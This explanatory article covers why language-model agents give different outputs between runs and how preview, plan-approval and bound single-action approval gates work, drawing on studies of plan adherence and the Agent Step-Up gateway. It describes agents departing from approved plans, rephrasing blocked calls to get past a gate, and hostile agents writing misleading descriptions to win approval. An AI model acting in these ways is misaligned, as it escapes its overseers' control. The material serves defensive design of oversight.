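# Preview and confirmation controls for language model outputs that vary between runs

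## Why outputs vary between runs, and what a gate can check

A language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, and its answer to the same instruction can vary between runs. In a chat, the answers mostly differ in wording. The differences matter more in an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a file editor or an email account. The agent writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, and ordinary software carries it out. A difference of a few characters in that request can change whether a customer gets a refund or which files get deleted.

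Developers put controls between an agent and the effects of its actions. A preview shows a proposed output, plan or action before it takes effect, and a confirmation asks a person to approve or reject it. Both come from conventional software, where clicking yes in a dialog box that asks "Delete 14 files?" deletes those 14 files and nothing else. If an agent generates its output again after the person has looked, the result may differ from what the person saw. How much protection remains depends on where the variation comes from and what the control checks.

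### Sampling and temperature

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder, the part of the software that makes the selection, draws one token and appends it to the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next step. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

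p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
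|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and denies the request in about two. The scores are the same in every run. The denials occur when the decoder draws a less likely token, so they are not malfunctions.

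A single draw can matter a great deal because everything after it depends on it. Hydari and Iqbal contrast a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" with one that selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries are nearly identical as text, but they return different sets of customers, and the agent's next step starts from those results. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a developer who fixes its starting value (the seed) and holds everything else constant will get the same tokens again, though it is difficult to hold everything else constant.

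### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software that offers this setting usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method known as greedy decoding. Commercial services often give different answers to identical requests even at this setting, although greedy decoding involves no random draw.

The most influential explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. It starts with how computers add floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

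The order of addition changes from one request to the next mainly because of batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics processors (GPUs), divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, one core can add up a whole row of numbers. With a small one, several cores would stand idle, so the kernel splits the row among them and then combines the partial sums. A change in server load can therefore change the order of addition and shift the scores in their last digits, which may change which of two almost tied tokens comes out on top. Many engineers blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish in an unpredictable sequence, but He shows that this cannot be the main cause, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data,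 repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same bits each time.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The eight "New York City" answers can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so nearly all the variation came from later near-ties between tokens. When the lab rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

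Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, confirm that near-ties contribute to this variation. They compared the top-ranked token at 32,640 steps of a small Qwen model when each text was processed alone and when it was processed in a batch of 32. The token changed at 62 steps (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the same text alone a second time changed nothing. The rate per step is low, but an answer has many steps. In their tests on school mathematics problems, before they applied their remedy, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one place when the batch size changed from one to 32.

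The remedies for this variation slow generation or reduce accuracy. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels took 42 with the improved version of its fixed-order kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving system, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens at full speed, checks them against a fixed-order calculation, and rolls back where they disagree, so that only the traffic that needs repeatability is slowed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove the near-ties through training. Their method cut the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

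A customer of a commercial service can't apply any of this from outside. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of requests sent to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, the answers still diverged occasionally, at a small number of token positions.

### Changed context, changed tools, changed models

Even a perfectly repeatable model is only guaranteed to give the same output for the same input, and a working agent seldom gets the same input twice. Hydari and Iqbal trace much of the variation in deployed agents to what surrounds the model. The software may retrieve different documents, carry over different notes from earlier sessions, or offer a different list of tools. A database row may change, a web service may time out, or the provider may replace the model with a newer version under the same name. Fixing the random seed doesn't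 prevent any of these changes.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Windows change while the agent is working, and a permission prompt may appear after the agent has formed its plan. A short delay can send a click to the wrong target. Over longer periods, the models, interfaces and tools all change, so a combination that passed its tests at release may behave differently months later.

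An agent's actions can vary between runs, as can its wording. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks at temperature 1. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference came from the model. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement between runs, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them 0.69. The final messages to the user matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases. Argument agreement was lower for vague requests (0.52) than for clearly specified tasks (0.72).

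Yagubyan found no significant link between whether runs agreed on arguments and whether they succeeded at the task. The choice of tools did matter, however. When runs mostly used the same tools in the same order, 90.2% succeeded, compared with 61.2% when they did not. The finding about arguments deserves some caution because the scoring checked only key arguments, such as a recipient's address or a date, against expected patterns, so a wrong sentence in the body of an email could pass. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. The results are still useful for designing a control. One that required the exact text of an earlier run would stop almost everything, while one that checked only tool names would let a changed recipient through.

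### Repeatable and wrong

Making an agent repeatable does not make it safe. If the highest-scoring token is wrong, greedy decoding selects it every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time gets the lowest score, 0. The paper therefore reports consistency separately from accuracy. Across 15 models, it found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases.

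*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compares how consistent models are with how often they are right. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, at temperature 0.7, by searching and reading a small set of documents. Ten runs on one question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Models were right on 82% to 87% of the questions where they used at most two different sequences, and on 41% to 65% of those where they used four or more. But on 5.5% to 10% of questions, the models followed a consistent path to a wrong answer. These cases made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four, and 25% of those of Llama 3.1 70B. Some were correct answers that the scoring rejected on the hardest questions, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Mehta estimates that about 70% of the consistent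 errors on those questions were real.

Running an agent several times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy by two percentage points at most. Answering only when three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but those models then left roughly four in ten questions unanswered. Comparing runs exposes errors that change from run to run, but catching errors that repeat requires a check based on something other than the agent's own answers, such as review by a person who knows what they wanted or a rule about what must never happen.

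### Who decides, and when

A gate is a point where a person, a model or a fixed rule allows or blocks an action. A gate that comes before the action takes effect can prevent harm, but a later one can only accept the result or trigger a repair, which is of little use if the action was irreversible.

| Who decides | Before the effect | After the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Confirms or rejects a command, a file change or a plan | Reads the finished work and keeps or reverts it |
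| A model | Judges each proposed tool call | Inspects the result or the log of actions |
| A fixed rule | Blocks calls that match a list or exceed a limit | Runs tests and triggers a rollback if they fail |

Fixed rules, models and people respond differently to variation when they act as gates. A fixed rule gives the same verdict whenever the action and the state it reads are the same, but the agent may phrase the same harmful action in several ways, and the rule has to cover them all. A model acting as a gate is subject to all the sources of variation described above, including near-ties, so in principle it can block a call once and allow an identical call the next time. People are not perfectly consistent either. What the gate examines matters at least as much as who decides. A gate that examines the final tool call checks exactly what will run, however the model arrived at it, but approving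 a preview doesn't provide that assurance if a new run then does the work, because the new run may produce a different action.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys the controls in 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen ask a person for approval while the agent is running, 16 let the user limit which files, tools or networks the agent can reach, and 14 accept written policies. Many systems combine these controls. In five of the 14 systems with written policies, the policy is enforced only by a plain-language instruction to the agent, so it is not a gate, because nothing stops an action if the agent doesn't follow the instruction.

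Most systems request approval for single commands or calls, while Devin, a coding agent, requests it for a plan and later for the resulting code changes. Gemini CLI in its restricted mode requests approval before every action. OpenAI's Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, and requests approval only when an action would reach outside it. Some prompts accept only yes or no. Others add an "always allow" button, and the LangChain framework lets the person edit the arguments before approving. Some prompts show only a request for permission and others show a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after, but the typical prompt shows a single line of raw command. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, so undisclosed controls would be missing from their counts, and the counts don't measure how many bad actions any of these gates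 stop.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and remaining harm

Two rates describe how well a gate separates good actions from bad. The catch rate, c, is the share of harmful or wrong actions it stops. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. Judging a gate takes both rates, because it could catch every bad action by stopping everything or avoid all false alarms by stopping nothing.

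If h is the rate at which an agent proposes harmful actions, the rate that gets past the gate is

remaining harm = h(1 − c)

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful, and the gate has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The gate stops 80 of the 100 harmful actions and lets 20 through, which is 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.002 of all actions, or two in every thousand. It also stops 198 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. More than two thirds of the 278 stops are therefore unnecessary, even with a false alarm rate of only 2%, because harmful actions are rare.

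In the formula, halving h has the same effect as raising c from 80% to 90%, so a better agent can substitute for a better gate. A single clean run proves little, because even with h at 1%, 99 out of 100 randomly chosen actions look fine. The value of c has to be measured, for people as much as for classifiers, and it holds only for the mix of errors in the test.

The formula assumes that each harmful action meets the gate only once and that all harmful actions are equally bad, but both assumptions often fail in practice. An agent whose call is blocked may try again in different words. If each of three attempts had an independent 80% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If ten of the 100 harmful actions in the example would permanently destroy data and all ten were among the 20 that got through, the gate would have stopped 80% of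 the harmful actions but prevented none of the worst damage. Rabanser and colleagues account for differences in severity by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They also keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability average, because 99 harmless runs could hide one catastrophe there.

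## Approving a plan that the agent then carries out freely

### Reviewing one run and executing another

A preview fails most simply when a person reviews one run and the system then executes a new one. For example, a developer might offer a dry run that lists the emails an agent would send, then restart the agent from the same request once the user approves. Suppose that a fraction q of runs on this request is harmful and that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The reviewer rejects every harmful preview, but the second run draws its tokens independently of the first, so it is still harmful with probability q, the same as without a review. If q is 5%, about 50 of every 1,000 approvals lead to a harmful run. If the system instead saves the reviewed output and executes that, none do.

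The preview would still be a good guide if two runs nearly always came out the same. When output i occurs with probability p_i, two independent runs both produce it with probability p_i², so the chance that they agree is

P(agree) = Σ_i p_i²

If an agent produces one output in 90% of runs and two others in 5% each, two runs match with probability 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815. Longer tasks make a match less likely. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of matching, all ten match with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. In Yagubyan's repeated office tasks, ten runs of one task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences on average, depending on the model. The runs that diverged did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases, so a monitor that compared only the first two calls with the preview would miss the other 40%. Many mismatches are harmless, so a low rate of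 agreement means that the reviewer has seen little of the executed run, not that much of it is dangerous.

A safe preview is still some evidence, because a reviewer seldom knows q in advance. Suppose that half of all tasks have q = 0 and half have q = 0.2, so that 10% of runs are harmful on average. All of the harmless tasks pass the preview, and so do 80% of the risky ones. Risky tasks then make up 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of those that pass, and the expected harm in the second run is 44% of 0.2, or 8.9%. One safe preview has lowered it only from 10% to 8.9%. Ten safe previews in a row would lower it to 1.9%, at ten times the cost. In general, with E for the average over tasks,

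P(harm after a safe preview) = (E[q] − E[q²]) / (1 − E[q])

How much a preview helps depends on how the harm is spread across tasks. If the same 10% came from one task in ten that goes wrong every time, a single preview would expose all of it. If every task had q = 0.1, the preview would not reduce the harm. Previewing a separate run therefore works well against errors that repeat from run to run and poorly against intermittent ones. The opposite is true of comparing several runs with one another.

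### What an approved plan fixes

An approved plan falls between a saved output and a fresh run. Its text is fixed, and having it in the agent's context makes some actions more likely than others. But the model generates the tool calls one at a time, only after the person has approved the plan.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which a planning component writes a plan to a file and the user either approves it or sends it back for revision. After approval, the agent can use all its tools, including file editing and command execution. If a failed test or a dependency conflict disrupts the plan, the agent can call the planning component again for a revised one.

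In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user who approves a plan also chooses which checks apply afterwards. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says the user can review each later edit by hand or, where it is available, continue in auto mode, in which a classifier helps decide what may run. It warns that approval is "not blanket permission for any method". Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

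Even a good plan leaves some choices to the agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying by credit card. In one task, the agent's plan earned full marks but included a step to select an itinerary from several suggestions, and the agent often picked one that did not fit the request. With no human involvement in the plan or its execution, 6% of attempts ended correctly, compared with 23% when people could correct individual actions.

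The participants also had trouble judging the plans. On the three tasks where the original plan was flawed, their trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and on how much they could intervene. Letting people edit the plans improved the worst plan but slightly lowered average quality, because some edits damaged correct plans. The agent's success rates are now out of date, but a step such as "select an itinerary" leaves the choice of itinerary open for any model.

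### How often agents keep to their plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents depart from plans they wrote themselves. The baseline agent has no explicit plan. It works in a loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons about the situation, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. In the second condition, Plan+ReAct, the model first writes a plan and then runs the same loop with the plan in its context, but nothing forces it to follow the plan. The third condition, Planning-as-Routing, uses ordinary software to impose the plan's structure on the work.

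The tests covered four benchmarks: 134 household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), 1,341 website tasks (Mind2Web), 204 more website tasks (WebArena) and 500 real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, attempted them with three random seeds each, at temperature 1 and with at most 24 actions per task.

A rule-based program, the verifier, compared each plan with the actions that followed. It removed text that did not describe an action, then matched the remaining steps to the agent's actions by purpose and target, such as "take" and "mug". A plan counted as kept only if the verifier could match every remaining step in the declared order, but the agent could take any number of extra actions in between. For example, an agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine could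 inspect a second countertop on the way without breaking its plan. The verifier did not check whether the actions succeeded.

The abstract reports that agents kept the declared structure in 22% to 45% of Plan+ReAct runs on three of the benchmarks. The results by model show a wider range:

| Plans kept under Plan+ReAct | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
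| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract's range omits Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench and all the WebArena results. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher WebArena figures to short plans, which they say average 3.3 to 3.8 steps. But their table lists WebArena averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, similar to or longer than those for Mind2Web and SWE-bench, so it is unclear why the WebArena figures are higher.

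The models kept longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept 39% of plans with four or five steps, 31% of those with six or seven, 10% of those with eight to ten, and 6% of longer ones. Much of this decline would occur even if the chance of keeping each step were constant, since a chance of 81% per step gives about 39%, 26% and 15% for the first three groups. The decline was steeper on ALFWorld, where Qwen kept 37%, 10% and 1% of plans in the same three groups. ALFWorld plans that divided the task into subgoals and smaller subtasks were kept especially rarely, between 1% and 11% of the time.

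These percentages depend heavily on what counts as keeping a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The verifier reached 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues take this to mean that the verifier does about as well as a person. The low agreement also means that a different but reasonable reading of the same runs could shift the totals considerably. The verifier may also account for part of the decline with plan length, because a longer plan gives it more steps it could fail to match.

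### Enforcing the plan with a program

In Planning-as-Routing the model names one of four planning modes, and a router, a fixed table that involves no further model output, passes the task to a program built for that mode. In the predefined mode, the program takes the agent through a complete plan without changing it. In the sequential mode, the agent may rewrite the remaining steps after each result. The hierarchical mode splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. In the search mode, the agent writes up to four competing plans and carries each one out from a reset starting point, and a model acting as judge then picks the best attempt. Oota and colleagues also forced every task through each mode in turn, to separate the effect of the mode from the model's choice of it. The success rates on ALFWorld were:

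| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Plan in context only | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Predefined, enforced | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Sequential, enforced | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Hierarchical, enforced | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Search, enforced | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |
| Mode chosen by the model, then enforced | 72.1% | 66.7% | 56.0% |

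The headline gain is from 48% for DeepSeek with a plan in context to 92% for DeepSeek in search mode. Extra attempts explain only a small part of it. Three runs without a plan, followed by the same judge, reached 52.6%, and a perfect choice among those runs would have reached 60.0%. But search mode needs an environment that the system can reset after each attempt, so it works in a simulated kitchen but not in a real mailbox. The router reached only 72.1% when the model chose the mode itself. Across the benchmarks, the model's choices did no better than assigning the same mix of modes to tasks at random.

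The predefined mode is the closest match to a user approving a plan, because only it carries out a single plan without revision. It improved on a plan in context by 7.6 points for DeepSeek, one point for Qwen and 36 points for Gemma. But on WebArena, DeepSeek did worse with a predefined plan (37.2%) than with a plan it could depart from (47.2%). These comparisons are imperfect because the model could choose any of the four modes for its plan under Plan+ReAct.

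Enforcing a plan fixes the order of its steps but does not guarantee that the agent finishes them. Oota and colleagues did not run the verifier on the enforced runs, because the program preserves the order by design. In the predefined mode, agents completed every step in only 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks. On SWE-bench, the two models with published figures did so in about 1% of tasks. The model still writes the command for each step, so fixing the command as well would require approval of the exact action.

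Plans that looked better were not much more likely to succeed. A separate model graded ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcomes, and the correlation between grade and success on individual tasks never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek's plans under Plan+ReAct averaged 2.84, but only 48% of the tasks succeeded. Most plans received high grades, which limits how strong the correlation could be, and human reviewers might notice different things. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a well-written plan will succeed.

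### When a departure is an error

One argument for holding agents to their plans is that they often act worse than they plan. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, each with a hidden formal description that determined which actions were possible. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan at once. When agents acted step by step and a single impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%.

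The paper also proves that acting step by step need not be harder than planning. An agent can fetch the task description, write a complete plan internally, execute it action by action and submit the result. If fetching takes c calls and the plan has n actions, this takes c + n + 1 calls, and an agent with that budget does at least as well as the planner alone. The shortfall therefore came from how the agents acted, often without inspecting the current state first. The proof assumes a complete task description and an environment without surprises, and an unfamiliar codebase or a live website meets neither condition.

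Larger tests on real software bugs support both sides. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it and validate the patch. They scored compliance as the geometric mean of three quantities: the share of phases the agent carried out (0.5 if it skipped reproduction and validation), the share in the right order, and a term that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. All four models solved fewer problems without the plan, and repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all of them. Developers interviewed for *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) similarly kept the plan visible during the work and split it into smaller units, because agents tended to lose the product's direction over time.

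However, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones for only two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed runs were, if anything, more compliant. A plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan. Each model also solved 4 to 16 problems without the plan that it consistently failed to solve with it. In those cases the agent had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". Their plan, though, was a general procedure in the agent's instructions, not a plan for one task that a person had approved.

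*VReAct* (2026), a much smaller pilot, found a difference in the same direction. Of the 12 runs that executed a plan, 1 was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 that executed none. The comparison pools runs from several configurations, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

Outcomes can also vary when the plan is fixed. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times on 497 problems. Depending on the model, 19% to 42% of the problems were solved in some runs but not in others. Some of this variation may reflect useful freedom, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest that practitioners who value flexibility leave the consistency of an agent's steps out of its overall reliability score and use it only for diagnosis.

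These experiments measured whether the agent solved the task or followed the steps, but none counted actions that an approver would have refused. Under the rule that Oota and colleagues used, an agent that carries out all six steps of a plan has kept to it even if it also deletes an unrelated folder, while an agent that skips a needless look into a drawer has not. The departures that matter to an approver are those that affect a file, a recipient or a permission that the plan did not cover. The agent's final report may not reveal them, since it can follow the plan more closely than the actions did.

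A reviewer can write limits into the plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* suggests adding a step that requires human approval before the agent publishes or sends anything. If that step exists only as text in the plan, nothing enforces it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 written project instructions against the changes that coding agents had made in public repositories, and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents followed many of the instructions every time and never followed many others.

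## Tying an approval to one exact action

A bound approval is valid only for the exact action shown to the reviewer. A system can implement this by storing the tool call that the agent proposes, showing that call to a person, and executing only the stored copy. Because the agent generates nothing between approval and execution, variation between runs can't change the approved action.

Without binding, an approval can cover a different action from the one the person saw. Binding is not yet standard. According to Wang and colleagues, LangChain's interrupt function, ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of mcp-guardian prompt the user about each call but attach the approval to the tool, not to the literal command. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten runtimes, the software frameworks in which developers build agents. They could measure binding in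 eight approval mechanisms, of which three bound the approval fully and one partly. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, for instance, a paused run resumes only if the arguments still match the approved ones.

### One email, step by step

Agent Step-Up (ASU), the design that Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026, puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for the mail server, the file system and the payment service, so every consequential call has to go through it.

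Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent submits a call to the email tool with a recipient, a subject and a body. The gateway puts the call into a standard form to remove trivial differences in spelling. It changes email addresses to lower case, makes file paths absolute and splits shell commands into lists of arguments. If a tool declares a fixed list of arguments, the gateway rejects any call with an argument not on the list.

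The result is a record of the tool, the type of effect, every argument, every recipient, the user, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation of what it is doing. The gateway writes the record as text under a published standard that fixes the order of the fields and the format of numbers, and then computes

h = SHA-256(record in standard form)

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing a single comma gives an unrelated one. The design assumes that nobody can construct two different records with the same digest.

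Programs that check a digest must use exactly the same standard form. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also binds approvals to digests, formats decimal numbers as Python does. Three of five sample numbers would give a different digest in a checker written in another language. Such a mismatch blocks a valid action but doesn't let a wrong one through.

The gateway then applies its policy to allow the call, deny it or ask the user for approval. If approval is needed, the gateway stores the record and gives the agent only an identifier. The user's phone loads the approval screen directly from the gateway, which builds it from the stored record. The title lists every recipient, each argument appears with its type and exact value, and invisible characters appear as codes. The agent's own description appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

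When the user approves, the phone signs with a passkey, a cryptographic key kept on the device. The signature covers

c = SHA-256(version, h, approval identifier, nonce, grant)

where the nonce is a random number for this approval alone, and the grant field is empty unless the user also allows similar actions later. A signature for this email is therefore useless for a different email, or for a second request to send the same one.

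The agent then returns with the identifier. The gateway changes the approval's status from approved to used in one indivisible step and sends the stored email. If the agent resubmits the arguments, the gateway computes their digest and runs nothing unless it matches h. The software adds little delay. Excluding the network and the user's decision, the median time was 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needs approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature.

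These controls protect only actions that must pass through the gate. *Guarded Commits* (2026) applies a similar design to merging code and requires that only the component that validates approvals hold the merge credential. The workflow also stores the person's decision, because an outside log may record the approval but not the evidence the person reviewed.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, includes a theorem that every protected call consumes an unused permit for exactly that operation and those arguments, and that each permit covers at most one call. A call consumes its permit even if the tool fails, so retrying a failed email requires a new approval. The theorem applies to calls that the gate sends out, but it can be harder to establish whether an effect occurred before a crash or restart.

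### The precedent in European payment law

Banks in the European Union already have to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to that exact payment. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), a customer must usually authenticate with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they possess (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces a code that the bank may accept only once. For remote payments, the code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, both of which the customer must know, and changing either invalidates the code. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. It also requires banks to protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering throughout authentication.

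The regulation does not prescribe a technique. The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, has confirmed that a bank may generate the code and link it to the payment at any stage before the customer's final authorisation, and need not do so on the customer's device.

Payments vary for harmless reasons too. A supermarket may not know the final price of an online order until staff have weighed the goods. A banking federation asked the regulator whether the final amount could exceed the approved one if the customer had accepted that possibility and the increase stayed within reasonable expectations. It argued that staff might pick the goods at 4 a.m., when the customer is not there to approve the new amount.

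The European Banking Authority rejected this. If the exact amount of a card payment is unknown in advance, the approval remains valid for an equal or lower final amount. If the final amount is higher, the bank must authenticate the customer again or decline the payment. A customer who approves €100 can therefore pay €96 without another step, but not €104. If the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must match the approved amount exactly.

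The regulation also lets banks skip this authentication in some cases, including payments to payees on a list the customer has approved, later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and remote payments of up to €30, within a limit of either €100 in total or five payments. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled a vote on a replacement for 14 December 2026, but most of its provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

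An agent's action usually has more fields that matter than a payment does. Kodathala and colleagues tested a screen that showed only the payee and the amount, while the gateway still bound every argument. With a simulated approver and honest descriptions from the agent, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% on the full screen. Binding kept the hidden fields from changing, but the approver could not object to an email body or an extra recipient that the screen didn't show.

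### What Agent Step-Up requires and proves

The design starts from seven properties that an approval should have:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing under the agent's control can read, forge or answer the approval |
| Effect binding | The executed action has the digest that the user's device signed |
| Freshness and single use | Each approval expires and causes at most one execution |
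| Trusted rendering | Trusted code draws the screen from the call, and different calls give different screens |
| Non-repudiation | A third party can verify the signature with the user's public key |
| Scope integrity | A grant for similar actions covers only what the user agreed to, within set limits |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by sending many requests |

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design's main properties by modelling it in Tamarin, a program that proves statements about security protocols or finds counterexamples. In the model, the agent is fully hostile and chooses every call and every word of explanation. The researchers tested 53 statements about ASU and several weakened variants, and each proved true or false as they had predicted.

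The proofs rely on up to three assumptions. The first is that the person bases the decision on the trusted part of the screen, not on the agent's explanation. The second is that only the holder of the device can register a user's first passkey. The third is that the approval page accurately shows the action whose digest the device is about to sign. This is needed because the passkey hardware does not display what it signs.

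Single use holds without any of these assumptions. Proving that the user's device signed the digest of the executed action requires only the assumption about registration. Proving that the user approved the executed action requires all three, and Tamarin found a counterexample when the researchers dropped any one of them.

The assumption about what the person reads is a claim about human behaviour, so a protocol proof cannot establish it. The proofs also cover a model of the protocol, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python. The researchers relied on automated tests of the code for the requirement that different actions never share a screen.

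*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares approval of a tool with approval of one exact call, using proofs checked by the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls, but whose model never obeys instructions in the content it reads. A scheme passes if the real agent reveals nothing to an outsider that the reference agent would not also reveal. In Dongol's email example, only exact approval passes, and only against an outsider who sees just the contents and order of messages. An outsider who also sees when each step happens could learn whether a private value equals the approved reply.

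### Fifteen models as approvers

Binding an approval to one action does not help if the approver accepts a wrong action. Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the approval screen affects that decision. They used language models as the approvers because some products already send approvals to a model. Fifteen current models from nine vendors judged 34 requests. In 23, the action departed from the user's task in a harmful way. The other 11 were harmless but resembled harmful actions, such as a large payment that the user had requested.

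Every prompt contained the user's own request and either the agent's description alone, the trusted screen with that description in its marked box, or the trusted screen without it. Each model judged every version four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, for 6,120 decisions in all.

| | Agent's description only | Trusted screen with description |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
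| Range across models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |
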